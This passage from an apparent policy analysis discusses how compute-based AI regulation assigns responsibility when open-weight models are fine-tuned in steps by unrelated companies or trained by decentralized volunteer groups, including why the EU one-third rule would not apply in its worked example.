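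Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, fit the financial comparison least well. A loan has one owner at a time, but thousands of companies can hold copies of the same model. Suppose one company trains a model with 80 units of compute and publishes it, a second improves it with 30 and publishes the result, and a third adds another 30. The final model has taken 140 units, but no company is responsible for the total under the affiliate and direction rules. A regulator with a connected-parts power could add the parts because each starts from the previous weights, but it would be linking companies that had no contact and no common plan.

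The law could treat the final model as above the threshold without holding the third company responsible for all 140 units. It could require that company to test what it changed and report the results, and hold the first two responsible only for the versions they published. The EU's one-third limit is meant to divide responsibility in this way, but the third company's 30 units are only 27 per cent of the 110 used by the first two, so the limit would not make it a provider.

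Volunteers who train a model together over the internet pose a similar problem. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups working on this kind of training had raised about $145 million. The start-ups' projects still had some central coordination, so a regulator could treat the coordinator as the developer, but several aimed to remove that coordination. If they succeed, no single party will direct the training, and the weights may have no owner whom a regulator could require to report the run.
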